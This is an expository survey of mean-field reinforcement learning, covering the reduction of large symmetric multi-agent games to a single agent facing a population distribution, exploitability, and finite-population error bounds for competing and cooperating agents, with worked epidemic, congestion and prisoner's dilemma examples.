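# Mean-field reinforcement learning as an approximation to symmetric multi-agent problems: what is proved and what is open

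## From many identical agents to one agent and a distribution

Mean-field reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good behaviour in very large groups of similar decision-makers. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. When thousands of agents affect one another, as drivers do on a road network or traders in a market, they can behave in too many combinations for a program to learn about each one. The mean-field approach therefore studies one representative agent facing the distribution of the whole group, such as the share of drivers on each road. This smaller problem describes an infinitely large group. The real agents, whose number N is finite, then use its solution, and the question is how much they lose by doing so.

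The term "mean field" comes from statistical physics, where one average field replaces the many forces between particles. Related models appeared early in economics and operations research; Bäuerle (2021), in *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes*, names "anonymous sequential games" and "oblivious games" as forerunners. The present theory began in 2006 and 2007, when Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, introduced mean-field games in continuous time. Gomes and co-authors extended them to discrete time and a finite set of states in 2010, according to Guo and Laurière's textbook *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026).

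Later, *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) adapted fictitious play, an old procedure in which players repeatedly respond to the average of past behaviour, and proved that it converges for one special class of games. Reinforcement learning methods followed in the late 2010s. In one early method, proposed by Yang and colleagues in 2018, each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours (as recounted in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, 2026).

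### One learner, then many

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state drawn from P(· | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and may also vary with time. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards over either H steps or an infinite horizon. With an infinite horizon, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

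If P and r are known and the horizon is finite, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The best action at the last step is the one with the highest immediate reward. At each earlier step, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. Reinforcement learning aims to find the same policy using only sampled experience.

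A Markov game extends the model to N agents, with the next state and every agent's reward depending on the actions of all N. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, describe two problems this creates. First, if each agent has k actions, there are k^N joint actions, so a table with one entry for each state and joint action grows exponentially in N. With two actions and 100 agents, there are about 10^30 joint actions. A neural network can replace the table, but the agents must still explore joint behaviour to train it. Second, all the agents learn at the same time. From any one agent's viewpoint, the environment changes as the others change their policies, but the convergence proofs for a single learner assume a fixed environment.

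### Counting agents instead of naming them

Many large groups have a structure that removes most of this complexity. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, describe this structure with two conditions. A game is symmetric if every player faces the same rules. It is anonymous if the others affect a player in the same way when they trade places with each other. When both conditions hold, an agent needs to know only how many of the others are in each state, not which ones.

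The empirical distribution records these counts as fractions:

μ_N(s) = (number of agents in state s) / N.

Bäuerle's example has five agents on the corners of a triangle. If their positions are (1, 2, 3, 1, 3), the empirical distribution is (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), and 30 arrangements of the agents share it. The 243 possible arrangements produce only 21 distributions.

The reduction in the number of states grows quickly with N. With 5 states and 100 agents there are 5^100 joint states, roughly 8 × 10^69, but only 4,598,126 ways to distribute 100 indistinguishable agents over the 5 states (the binomial coefficient "104 choose 4"). For agents who share one objective, Bäuerle and Höfer (2023) proved in *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models* that the optimal value is the same whether the controller sees the full list of states or only the empirical distribution. In their two-state illustration,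 2^N joint states become N + 1. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) applies the same invariance to learning. The function that scores states and actions does not change when agents swap places, so a learner can take the distribution as its input.

The reduction so far is exact, but the reduced problem can still be too big. With 1,000 agents and the same 5 states, there are about 42 billion empirical distributions, and the system moves among them at random. The next step introduces the approximation by letting N go to infinity. If agents moved independently, the fraction of them in a state that each occupies with probability 0.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.04 for 100 agents and 0.004 for 10,000, shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. In the limit, the fluctuation disappears and the empirical distribution becomes deterministic. This limiting distribution is called the mean field.

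Agents in a game influence each other, so the ordinary law of large numbers is not enough to justify replacing them with a distribution. The justification comes from a result called propagation of chaos, by which agents in a large group with weak ties behave almost independently once the mean field is given. Carmona and Laurière list its assumptions: agents are statistically interchangeable, each has little influence on the rest, and N is large. Shocks that hit all agents at once, known as common noise, do not average out, so the mean field remains random.

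A deterministic mean field also simplifies the policies. The time determines the population distribution, so an agent's policy can depend only on the time and its own state. Real agents can follow such a policy, called decentralised, without observing or communicating with each other.

### How the population moves

The limit problem needs a rule for the movement of the mean field. Suppose that the population has distribution μ and everyone uses policy π. The share of agents in state s′ one step later is

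Γ(μ, π)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ).

The population update map Γ divides the agents in each state s among the actions according to π, then moves each group according to the transition probabilities P. Because P depends on μ, doubling the share of agents in a state can more than double its effect on the next distribution.

How strongly Γ reacts to a small change in μ matters for almost everything that follows. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two distributions, whatever common policy the agents use. Guo and Laurière's epidemic model gives a case that one can work out by hand. Agents are either susceptible or infected. A susceptible agent who socialises catches the disease with probability w times the infected share x, one who keeps away from others does not catch it, and an infected agent recovers with probability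 p. Take w = 0.8 and p = 0.2. If everybody socialises, the infected share after one step is

x′ = 0.8x + 0.8x(1 − x) = 1.6x − 0.8x².

A population with no infection stays at zero, while one with 1% infected goes to 1.6%, 2.5%, 4.0%, 6.3% and 9.7% in five steps. L is 1.6 here, and near zero each step multiplies the gap between the two populations by almost that much. If everybody keeps away from others, x′ = 0.8x and gaps shrink, but L is the worst case over all policies. Yardim and colleagues use a general lemma that bounds L in terms of the sensitivity of P to the state, the action and the population. Here it gives 2.4, so the bound can be well above the true constant.

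A map is non-expansive if L is at most 1 and contractive if L is below 1. If the transition probabilities don't depend on the population, Γ is multiplication by a matrix of probabilities, which never increases distances.

The epidemic also shows why L matters for finite groups. If each of 100 agents independently starts out infected with probability 0.01, there is a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance that nobody is infected and the disease never appears. The mean field always starts at 1% infected and reaches about 10% after five steps. When nobody starts out infected, an initial error of one percentage point therefore grows to about ten, and the mean field predicts an epidemic that doesn't happen.

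### Competing agents and cooperating agents

Two limit problems are called mean-field. In a mean-field game, each agent tries to maximize its own reward. In mean-field control, all agents share one objective, usually the average reward, so the problem can be viewed as a central planner choosing the policy for everyone.

*Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), includes a population version of the prisoner's dilemma in which competing agents and a planner choose differently. Each agent cooperates or defects once. If a share c of the population cooperates, a cooperator receives 3c − (1 − c) = 4c − 1 and a defector receives 4c. Defecting always yields 1 more, so competing agents all defect and receive 0. The average reward in the population is c(4c − 1) + (1 − c)4c = 3c, so a planner has everyone cooperate, for a reward of 3. The survey measures this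 kind of loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best attainable average reward divided by the average reward in the worst equilibrium. Here the ratio is 3 to 0, so it has no finite value.

A competing agent treats the mean field as given, because one agent among infinitely many cannot change it. The planner accounts for how its choice of policy changes the mean field. Mean-field control is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the distribution, while a mean-field game is a fixed-point problem in which the policy must be a best response to the mean field it produces.

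### A fixed deadline or a steady state

Both kinds of problem have several time formulations, and most results concern one of two. The finite-horizon formulation starts from a given distribution μ₀ and runs for H steps, during which both the population distribution and the policy may change. A good policy usually changes over time even if the rules don't, because the population distribution is different at step 30 than at step 3.

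In the stationary discounted formulation, the horizon is infinite, rewards are discounted by a factor γ, and agents use the same policy π at every step. The population distribution μ must stay unchanged under that policy, so μ = Γ(μ, π). Individual agents still change state, but the share of agents in each state stays constant. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The starting distribution is part of the solution, whereas in the finite-horizon problem it is an input.

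A single distribution is easier to compute than a whole path, but it holds less information. In the epidemic with everyone socialising, the infected share stays constant at 0 and also at 75%. The stationary formulation can describe the population at either level, but not the outbreak in which the share rises from 1% to 75%. Laurière and colleagues make the same objection to using it for moving crowds.

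### Equilibrium and exploitability

For the finite-horizon game, write V(π′; π) for the expected total reward of one agent who uses policy π′ while the rest of the infinite population uses π. The mean field follows μ_{t+1} = Γ(μ_t, π_t) from μ₀, and the single agent's choice does not affect it. The exploitability of π is the most that the agent can gain by deviating:

E(π) = max over π′ of V(π′; π) − V(π; π).

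A mean-field equilibrium is a policy with E(π) = 0. In the stationary formulation, it is a pair (μ, π) such that μ = Γ(μ, π) and no other policy has a higher return against μ.

The same definition works with N players. Write J_N(π′; π) for the expected reward of one player who uses π′ while the other N − 1 use π, with rewards and transitions that depend on the empirical distribution. Then

E_N(π) = max over π′ of J_N(π′; π) − J_N(π; π).

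If E_N(π) is at most ε, then the agents are in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game when they all use π. When ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

E and E_N can differ for the same policy. In the prisoner's dilemma with N players, a player's own action shifts the share of cooperators by 1/N, which reduces the advantage of defecting from 1 in the limit to 1 − 4/N. With more than four players, defection is still the best choice whatever the others do. With two players, each receives 0 if both defect, but a player who switches to cooperation receives 1. Universal defection therefore has exploitability 0 in the limit and 1 in the two-player game.

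### Two questions about the limit

Writers often say that mean-field games "approximate" games with many players. Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of this claim, as do Guo and Laurière.

One claim is that if N agents all use the policy π from a mean-field equilibrium, E_N(π) is small and goes to zero as N grows. An engineer who wants to issue a policy that no user has much reason to abandon needs to know whether this holds. It is usually the easier claim to prove, and the proof does not require the N-player game to have an exact equilibrium. The claim does have to specify which deviations count, because a guarantee against players who see only their own state is weaker than one against a player who observes everyone.

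The other claim starts from the finite games. It is that if we choose a Nash equilibrium of the N-player game for each N, these equilibria approach a mean-field equilibrium as N grows. A forecaster who wants to know what self-interested agents will do needs this claim. A positive answer to the engineer's question does not settle it, because the finite games may have both the approximate equilibrium that the limit supplies and others that resemble nothing in the limit.

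In the prisoner's dilemma, the answer to both questions is yes, because universal defection is the only equilibrium of the finite game when N is greater than four, and the only one in the limit. The answers are less favorable for games with states and several time steps.

For cooperating agents, the corresponding questions are whether the best value N agents can reach approaches the limit value as N grows, and whether a policy that is optimal in the limit problem comes close to that best value when N agents use it.

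### Where error comes from

A trained policy can fall short in the real game for reasons that have nothing to do with the size of the group. A short inequality separates them. Let δ_N be the largest difference, over all π′, between the N-player reward J_N(π′; π) and the limit reward V(π′; π). Replacing each J_N in the definition of E_N(π) by the matching V changes the result by at most δ_N each time, so

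E_N(π) ≤ E(π) + 2δ_N.

The term δ_N is the finite-population error, which shrinks only if the group is larger or the game is less sensitive to its own fluctuations. E(π) is zero for an exact mean-field equilibrium, but in practice four things keep it positive.

- Regularisation. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward, because best responses then change smoothly with the population. The price is that they solve a slightly different game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an entropy bonus (the usual measure of randomness) of weight 1 leads agents to cooperate 27% of the time, and the exploitability in the original limit game is 0.27 however long they train. A smaller weight reduces this bias, but it also removes some of the smoothness.
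- Function approximation. A neural network or a grid may be unable to represent the right policy or value. In mean-field control the distribution itself is an input, and a grid over distributions on 5 states in steps of 1% has 4,598,126 points, exactly as many as there are empirical distributions of 100 agents.
- Sampling. The learner estimates rewards and transitions from finite data. Yardim and colleagues collect guarantees under which accuracy ε takes a number of samples that grows like 1/ε² in the best cases and like 1/ε^(4k) in another, where k is the number of actions. With two actions, halving ε then multiplies the data by 4 or by 256.
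- Unfinished optimisation. Even with a perfect model, an iterative method stops after finitely many rounds. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) contains a proof that exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t with training time t, in finite-horizon and discounted games, and recommends exploitability as the measure to monitor during training.

Such monitoring usually takes place in the limit game, where it measures E(π) and gives no information about δ_N. Searching for profitable deviations in an N-agent simulation measures E_N(π), without separating the five errors that contribute to it.

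## Error bounds for competing agents

Suppose all N players use the policy π from a mean-field equilibrium. Then E(π) = 0, so the inequality E_N(π) ≤ E(π) + 2δ_N leaves only the finite-population error, 2δ_N. The players are therefore in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2δ_N.

Guo and Laurière write out the argument behind this inequality as a chain of three steps. For any deviation π′,

J_N(π′; π) ≤ V(π′; π) + δ_N ≤ V(π; π) + δ_N ≤ J_N(π; π) + 2δ_N.

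The first and last steps switch between the real game and the limit. The middle step, the only one that uses the equilibrium, holds because π is a best response to the mean field. The rest of the proof bounds δ_N.

### How far the crowd strays from the mean field

The distance between two distributions is the sum over all states of the absolute differences between their shares. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Let D_t be the expected distance at step t between the empirical distribution of the N players and the mean field. Yardim and colleagues bound D_t for finite-horizon games whose rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the distribution, meaning they change at most in proportion to the distance between distributions.

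At step 0 the players draw their states independently, so the only error is sampling noise. With |S| for the number of states,

D_0 ≤ 1.25 |S| / √N.

For 5 states and 100 players, the bound is 0.63. If the five states are equally likely, the true value is about 0.16, so the bound's constant is about four times too large. Both values shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of players.

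After that, the players have all reacted to the same crowd, and their states are no longer independent. Their next moves still are, given everybody's current state. Each step therefore adds fresh sampling noise of the same size as at the start. Meanwhile, the population update map Γ carries the old error forward and stretches it by a factor of at most L:

D_{t+1} ≤ L D_t + 1.25 |S| / √N,

and so

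D_t ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + L^t) × 1.25 |S| / √N.

Only the stretching under the policy in use matters here. In the epidemic model of the previous section, each step multiplies gaps by 0.8 if everybody keeps away from others, and by up to 1.6 if everybody socialises. With 10,000 players, the noise term is 0.025. After ten steps, the sum in brackets is 4.6 in the first case and 291 in the second, so the bounds on the distance are 0.11 and 7.3. The distance between two distributions is never more than 2, so the second bound is uninformative. Lowering it to 0.11 would take about 41 million players.

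A player who deviates also changes the population distribution. Because one player is 1/N of the population, its own move can shift the distribution by at most 2/N per step. The other players respond to that shift, and L bounds their response as before. The recursion for D_t therefore gains a term of 2/N. In a large group, the deviator's effect on the distribution is small compared with the sampling noise from the other players. With 10,000 players, the added term is 0.0002 and the noise is 0.025.

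### From distances to rewards

The crowd affects the deviator's reward in two ways. One is direct, because the reward at step t depends on the distribution at that step. If ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, this error is at most ℓ D_t. The other is indirect. The crowd also influenced the deviator's transitions at all earlier steps, so the deviator may now be in a different state than it would have been in the limit. If κ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this second error is at most

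(κ/2) (D_0 + D_1 + … + D_{t−1}).

Adding both errors over the H steps gives a bound on δ_N. When L = 1, D_t grows in proportion to t, the accumulated sum in proportion to t², and the total in proportion to H³. The exploitability is then at most a constant times H³/√N. For other values of L, the theorem of Yardim and colleagues reads

E_N(π) ≤ constant × H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N).

The number of players needed to keep the same guarantee over a longer horizon depends heavily on L. Increasing H from 10 to 20 requires about 20 times as many players when L = 0.8, 64 times as many when L = 1, and nearly 200,000 times as many when L = 1.6. Lower bounds, covered later, address whether the error in real games can be as large as the bound allows.

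Numerical bounds from this theorem are best computed with the value of L for the specific game. The explicit constants in the paper's appendix instead use the general lemma's bound on L, which can be far too large. For example, suppose agents always reach the neighbouring cell they choose and do not hinder each other. The true L is at most 1, because the transitions do not depend on the population, but the lemma gives 2. After 20 steps, the sum 1 + L + … + L^20 is at most 21 with the true constant and about two million with the lemma's.

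### What each theorem assumes

The earliest of the general discrete-time results is in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016). Saldi, Başar and Raginsky proved that for every ε there is a number N(ε) such that the mean-field equilibrium policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium in every game with at least N(ε) players. Of the general results, this one gives the least information about N, because they did not say how large N(ε) is. But their model is very broad: costs are discounted over an infinite horizon, states can be points in a continuous space, costs can be unbounded, and the population can affect both costs and transitions.

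The theorem needs somewhat more than continuity, which is how its assumptions are usually summarized. Costs and transition probabilities must depend continuously on the distribution, uniformly over all states and actions, and unbounded costs must satisfy growth conditions. The equilibrium policy must also vary continuously with the state. This is restrictive in a continuous space, where a good policy often changes abruptly at a threshold, such as a price above which a trader sells and below which the trader holds. With finitely many states and actions, these extra conditions hold automatically, because every policy on a finite set of states is continuous and continuity in the distribution is always uniform.

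The theorem in Guo and Laurière's textbook also gives no rate. It covers finite horizons and assumes that transitions do not depend on the population, so agents interact only through rewards. It is more general than the others in that the reward can depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, not just the distribution of states. The proof is short because agents who don't affect each other's transitions remain independent at every step, so the population's sampling error does not accumulate over time.

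If the reward is Lipschitz and not merely continuous, the same independence also gives a convergence rate. Each of the H steps contributes an error of order 1/√N, so the total error is of order H/√N. For the same game, the general theorem with L = 1 gives a bound of order H³/√N. At a horizon of 20, the two bounds differ by a factor of 400, apart from constants, so it is useful to check whether the population affects the dynamics before using the general bound.

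For stationary discounted games, Yardim and colleagues assume that Γ is non-expansive under every policy, and that the N players draw their starting states independently from the equilibrium distribution. The same recursion then has L = 1, with a slightly better noise term, and gives D_t ≤ 2(t + 1)√|S| / √N. The error still grows with time, but discounting outweighs linear growth. After the sum over earlier steps and the discounted sum over all steps, the exploitability is at most a constant times

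(1 − γ)^(−3) / √N.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − γ). If the constant in the bound is 1, guaranteeing that no player can gain more than 1% of this maximum requires about 10^8 players when γ = 0.9 and 10^12 when γ = 0.99. These numbers are sufficient, but a particular game may need far fewer players.

If Γ is strictly contractive, the error levels off instead of growing, and 1/(1 − L) replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound. If Γ is expansive, the recursion still gives a 1/√N rate as long as γL < 1, because discounting then shrinks errors faster than the dynamics amplify them. With γ = 0.99, this requires L to be below about 1.01.

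Continuous-time theory had error rates earlier. Yardim and colleagues list an error of order N^(−1/(d+4)) from a 2013 analysis by René Carmona and François Delarue, where N is the number of players and d is the dimension of the state space. Halving this error takes 32 times as many players when d = 1 and 64 times as many when d = 2, compared with 4 times as many under a 1/√N rate. The exponent depends on d because a random sample fills a high-dimensional space slowly.

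| Result | Game | Main assumptions | Bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saldi and colleagues | Infinite horizon, discounted | Uniform continuity in the distribution; continuous equilibrium policy | Goes to 0, no rate |
| Guo and Laurière | Finite horizon | Transitions ignore the population; continuous rewards | Goes to 0, no rate |
| Carmona and Delarue | Continuous time, d-dimensional states | Affine drift; Lipschitz derivatives | Order N^(−1/(d+4)) |
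| Yardim and colleagues, finite horizon | H steps | Lipschitz rewards and transitions | Order H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N), or H³/√N if L = 1 |
| Yardim and colleagues, stationary | Infinite horizon, discounted | Lipschitz rewards and transitions; non-expansive Γ | Order (1 − γ)^(−3) / √N |

All of these discrete-time theorems take a mean-field equilibrium as their starting point. How to find one is a separate problem.

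### One step and two actions

A game small enough to solve by hand shows when the error is actually of order 1/√N and when that rate is an artefact of the proof. Guo and Laurière illustrate their theorem with a congestion reward. There is a single state, and an agent who takes action a receives u(a) − λ × (share of the population taking a). The actions could be two roads that each get slower as they fill up. Let the game last one step, and let b = u(0) − u(1) be the advantage of road 0 when both are equally full.

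In the limit, agents spread out until both actions pay the same. If b is smaller than λ in absolute value, this happens when the share taking action 0 is

x = 1/2 + b/(2λ).

With λ = 1 and b = 0.5, three quarters of the population take action 0. The equilibrium policy is to choose action 0 with probability 0.75.

Now let N players use this policy, and consider one of them. Whichever action the player takes, its own presence adds 1/N to the share of that action. The other N − 1 players add x(N − 1)/N to action 0 on average, and (1 − x)(N − 1)/N to action 1. The expected payoff of action 0 minus that of action 1 is therefore

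b − λ(2x − 1)(N − 1)/N = b − b(N − 1)/N = b/N.

The reward is linear in the share, so random variation in the players' choices averages out and does not affect this result. Only the 1/N effect of the player's own presence remains. A player already takes the better action with probability 0.75, so the gain from always taking it is a quarter of the gap between the two actions' expected rewards, or 0.125/N.

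The general proof gives a bound far above the true exploitability of this game because it takes the absolute value of the crowd's deviation before averaging, so positive and negative deviations can't cancel. For 100 players, the bound is about 0.07, while the true exploitability is 0.00125. A smoothly curved reward would behave much like the linear one, since the average effect of curvature is proportional to the variance of the share, which is of order 1/N.

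A kink changes the rate. Let action 1 always pay 0, and let action 0 pay

−(x − 1/2) + 0.5 |x − 1/2|,

where x is again the share taking action 0. This payoff falls as the action becomes more crowded, with a slope of −1.5 below one half and −0.5 above. It is zero at x = 1/2, so the only mean-field equilibrium is to choose each action with probability 1/2.

With N players, the share fluctuates around 1/2, and the two sides of the kink don't cancel. An action that is five points less crowded than expected pays 0.075, while one that is five points more crowded costs only 0.025. Fluctuations therefore make action 0 attractive on average. When a player takes action 0 and N is even, the expected value of |x − 1/2| is about 0.4/√N, and the player's own presence raises the expected share by 1/(2N). The expected payoff is then about

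0.2/√N − 1/(2N).

Action 1 still pays 0. The policy takes action 0 half the time, so the exploitability is half of this amount.

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward: payoff gap | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Linear reward: exploitability | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| Kinked reward: payoff gap | 0.0149 | 0.0019 |
| Kinked reward: exploitability | 0.0074 | 0.00097 |

A hundredfold increase in N divides the exploitability by 100 in the linear game but by less than 8 in the kinked one. (The kinked game's ratio approaches 10 for larger N, as the 1/(2N) term becomes negligible.) The kinked reward is Lipschitz, and the game has no dynamics that could amplify the error. Therefore, no proof that assumes only Lipschitz rewards can improve on the 1/√N rate, even for single-step games, though a proof that assumes smooth rewards might.

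The kink also shifts the finite game's equilibrium. The two actions give the same expected reward when every player chooses action 0 with probability about 0.517 for N = 100 and about 0.502 for N = 10,000. The mean-field probability of 0.5 is close to these values but slightly too low.

### Players who watch the crowd

The discrete-time theorems cover only deviations to policies that depend on the time and the player's own state. Saldi and colleagues include this restriction in the definition of their solution concept, the Markov-Nash equilibrium. The restriction makes no difference in an infinite population, but in a finite one a player who can see the others has an advantage.

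Suppose there are two places, and at each step an agent's reward is minus the share of the population in its place. Each agent starts in either place with probability 1/2 and can move between them without penalty. "Everybody stays put" is a mean-field equilibrium because each place always contains half of the population. It is also an exact equilibrium among N players who see only their own state, since moving would not reduce the crowding a player expects.

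But one of the two places almost always has fewer players than the other. A player who can count the others moves there at the first opportunity and stays. With 100 players, this player gains 0.04 at every later step, and with 10,000 players, 0.004. Exploitability, as the theorems define it, is exactly zero in this game however long it lasts, but the informed player's total gain grows with each step. A traffic operator who recommends routes to drivers with live congestion maps should care more about the informed player's gain than about exploitability.

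With Lipschitz rewards and transitions, even a player who sees everything can gain only order 1/√N over a fixed horizon. Let V_t(s) be the most that an agent in state s can earn from step t onwards in the limit game. Against the mean field, the immediate reward plus the expected V_{t+1} is at most V_t(s) for every action. Against the actual population, this sum can exceed V_t(s) by at most a constant times the current distance from the mean field. Adding these excesses over all steps shows that an informed player earns at most the limit value plus a constant times D_0 + … + D_{H−1}. The constant grows with the horizon, and the distances D_t can grow exponentially if L is above 1. Information therefore does not change the dependence on N, but it can raise an error from zero to order 1/√N.

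### Capacity limits

Continuity in the distribution is a harder assumption to drop. Many real systems have thresholds, such as the load above which a server fails or the number of cars that fills a car park. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 if at most half of the players take it and 0 otherwise, while the main road always gives a reward of v.

If v = 0.25, there is no mean-field equilibrium, because everyone prefers the shortcut when at most half of the population takes it and no one does when more than half take it. The finite game still has an equilibrium. With 100 players, each takes the shortcut with probability about 0.53, which leaves it below capacity a quarter of the time. Yardim and colleagues exclude such games by assuming Lipschitz rewards, and note that an equilibrium may not exist without this assumption. Guo and Laurière prove existence for finite horizons when rewards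 and transitions are continuous.

If v = 1, the limit game has equilibria, but one of them is useless as an approximation to the N-player game. In this equilibrium, half of the population takes the shortcut, which is then exactly at capacity. Both routes yield 1, so nobody gains by switching. But when N is even and each of N players chooses the shortcut with probability 1/2, a player who takes it finds it overloaded half the time. The shortcut then yields 0.5 on average and the main road yields 1, so a player gains 0.25 by always taking the main road. This gain is the same for every even N, because the chance of finding the shortcut overloaded stays at one half no matter how small the fluctuations in the fraction of players taking it become.

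The same game has other equilibria with low exploitability. Suppose the policy sends 40% of the players to the shortcut. With 100 players, a driver on the shortcut meets an overload about 2% of the time, and the exploitability is below 0.01. With 10,000 players, overloads practically never happen. A safety margin keeps exploitability low if it is wide compared with the random fluctuations in the share of players on the shortcut, which are about 5 percentage points for 100 players and 0.5 for 10,000.

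Replacing the threshold with a steep ramp makes the reward Lipschitz, so the theorems apply again. But a ramp of width w has Lipschitz constant 1/w, so the error bound becomes proportional to 1/(w√N). The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee when the ramp is narrower than the fluctuations.

### Many states

The constants in these rates also grow with the number of states, in proportion to |S| in the finite-horizon theorem and to √|S| in the stationary one. This hardly matters for small models. With 5 states, the finite-horizon bound on the initial distance D_0 falls to 0.1 at about 3,900 players, but on a grid of 100 by 100 cells (10,000 states), it takes about 16 billion.

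Part of this comes from a loose step in the proof. The stationary theorem bounds the noise using squared differences, and the same method applies to finite horizons, where it reduces the 16 billion to 4 million. The rest reflects a real gap between the empirical distribution and the mean field. If 1,000 people are spread over 10,000 equally likely cells, at least 9,000 cells are empty, and the distance between the two distributions is at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. By this measure, the mean field gives almost no information about where the people are.

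How much that matters depends on the reward. If agents avoid others in their own cell, the reward depends on the number of people in each cell, and the mean field predicts a small fraction of a person where there is really one or nobody. If they respond only to how full each of four districts is, the reward depends on four shares, and with 1,000 people those shares are within a few percentage points of their mean-field values at the start.

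## Error bounds for cooperating agents

When all agents share one objective, we compare two optimal values rather than check whether one agent could gain by deviating. Let W(μ) be the highest average reward that an infinite population can earn from a starting distribution μ, and W_N(μ) the highest that N agents can earn when μ is their empirical distribution. The limit is a good approximation if W_N is close to W and N agents using a policy that is optimal in the limit earn nearly W_N.

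Agents with a common controller can correlate their actions. Suppose 100 agents each choose one of two roads, once, and their shared reward is −|x − 1/2|, where x is the share on the first road. In the limit of infinitely many agents, everybody can flip a fair coin, which splits the population exactly in half and earns 0. A hundred agents who flip coins earn −0.04 on average (about −0.4/√N for N agents), but a controller who sends 50 agents down each road earns 0. The optimal value is therefore 0 both for 100 agents and in the limit, and the whole loss comes from flipping the coins independently.

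Finite groups can also beat the limit. If chance alone decides each agent's road and the reward is +|x − 1/2|, 100 agents earn 0.04 and an infinite population earns nothing. A bound on the difference between W_N and W therefore consists of two inequalities:

W_N ≥ W − error and W_N ≤ W + error.

To prove the first bound, it is enough to give N agents the policy from the mean-field limit and measure how much they lose. The second requires bounding how much N agents could gain from any joint plan, including plans that correlate their actions. Samuel Daudin, François Delarue and Joe Jackson, who studied agents moving in continuous space, named these the easy and the hard inequality.

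### The distribution as the state

Single-agent dynamic programming assigns a value to each of the agent's states. A planner for a whole population cannot do this, because an agent's best action also depends on the states of the others. Suppose the agents live in two places and the planner wants an even split. An agent on the left should stay if the population is already evenly split, but if everybody is on the left, half of them should move. Solving the problem again from "the agent is on the left" amounts to placing the whole population there, and the resulting plan contradicts the original one. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2021) call this difficulty time-inconsistency in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States*.

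The remedy, known as lifting, is to make the distribution itself the state. An action is then a decision rule h, which gives the probability of each individual action in each individual state. The next state is Γ(μ, h), and the reward r(μ, h) is the population's average. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, proved that the optimal value Q(μ, h) of using h now and acting optimally afterwards satisfies

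Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ max over h′ of Q(Γ(μ, h), h′).

This is the Bellman equation with distributions in place of states. The lifted process is deterministic even though every agent moves at random. Gu and colleagues also let rewards and transitions depend on the distribution of actions.

The epidemic model from the first section, run for three steps, shows how the calculation works. At each step, a susceptible agent earns 0.25 by socialising and 0 by keeping away from others, and an infected agent earns −1. The lifted state is the infected share x.

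- At the last step, socialising has no later cost, so every susceptible agent socialises. The average reward is 0.25(1 − x) − x = 0.25 − 1.25x.
- With two steps left, a susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8x, which costs 1.25 at the last step. Socialising is worthwhile if 0.25 exceeds 0.8x × 1.25 = x, so the threshold is 25% infected. The value is 0.5 − 3.25x + x² below the threshold and 0.25 − 2x above it.
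- With three steps left, the same calculation with this value function puts the threshold at about 10.4%.

Competing agents would all go on socialising up to about 15.5%, because each of them ignores the people it might infect later.

The drawback of lifting is the size of the new problem. With 5 states and 2 actions, a grid in steps of 10% has 1,001 distributions and 161,051 decision rules, or about 161 million pairs.

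### A bound for discrete time

Gu and colleagues compare a policy's reward with N agents to its reward in the limit. The policy may depend on an agent's own state and on the current distribution. They prove that, for every policy in a suitable class, the two rewards differ by at most C/√N. The best values within the class therefore also differ by at most C/√N, and a policy that is optimal in the limit is within 2C/√N of the best policy in the class for N agents. The constant C grows with the numbers of states and actions like √|S| + √|A|, where A is the set of actions.

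The proof resembles the one for competing agents. Both systems start from the same distribution, so the initial error is zero. Each step adds sampling noise from the agents' random actions and from their random moves. With 5 states and 10,000 agents, the noise from the moves is at most 0.053. The existing error grows by a factor of at most (2κ + 1)(1 + ρ) per step, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities and ρ that of the policy as a function of the distribution. The discounted sum of the errors is finite if

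γ (2κ + 1)(1 + ρ) < 1.

This condition is restrictive even if the policy ignores the distribution (ρ = 0). A discount factor of 0.99 then requires κ to be below about 0.005. In the epidemic model κ is 0.8, so γ must be below 0.385, which gives an effective horizon of less than two steps. With the model's true stretching factor, L = 1.6, the same argument works up to γ = 0.625.

Beyond that point the error still vanishes, but more slowly. The distance between two distributions never exceeds 2, so it stops growing after about ln √N / ln L steps, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of later rewards. This gives a bound of order N^(−ln(1/γ) / (2 ln L)). For γ = 0.9 and L = 1.6 this is N^(−0.11), and halving it takes nearly 500 times as many agents. Motte and Pham (2023), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, proved a general infinite-horizon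 bound in which the error is likewise the ordinary sampling error raised to an explicit power of at most 1. They also showed how to turn a near-optimal policy for the limit into a near-optimal one for N agents.

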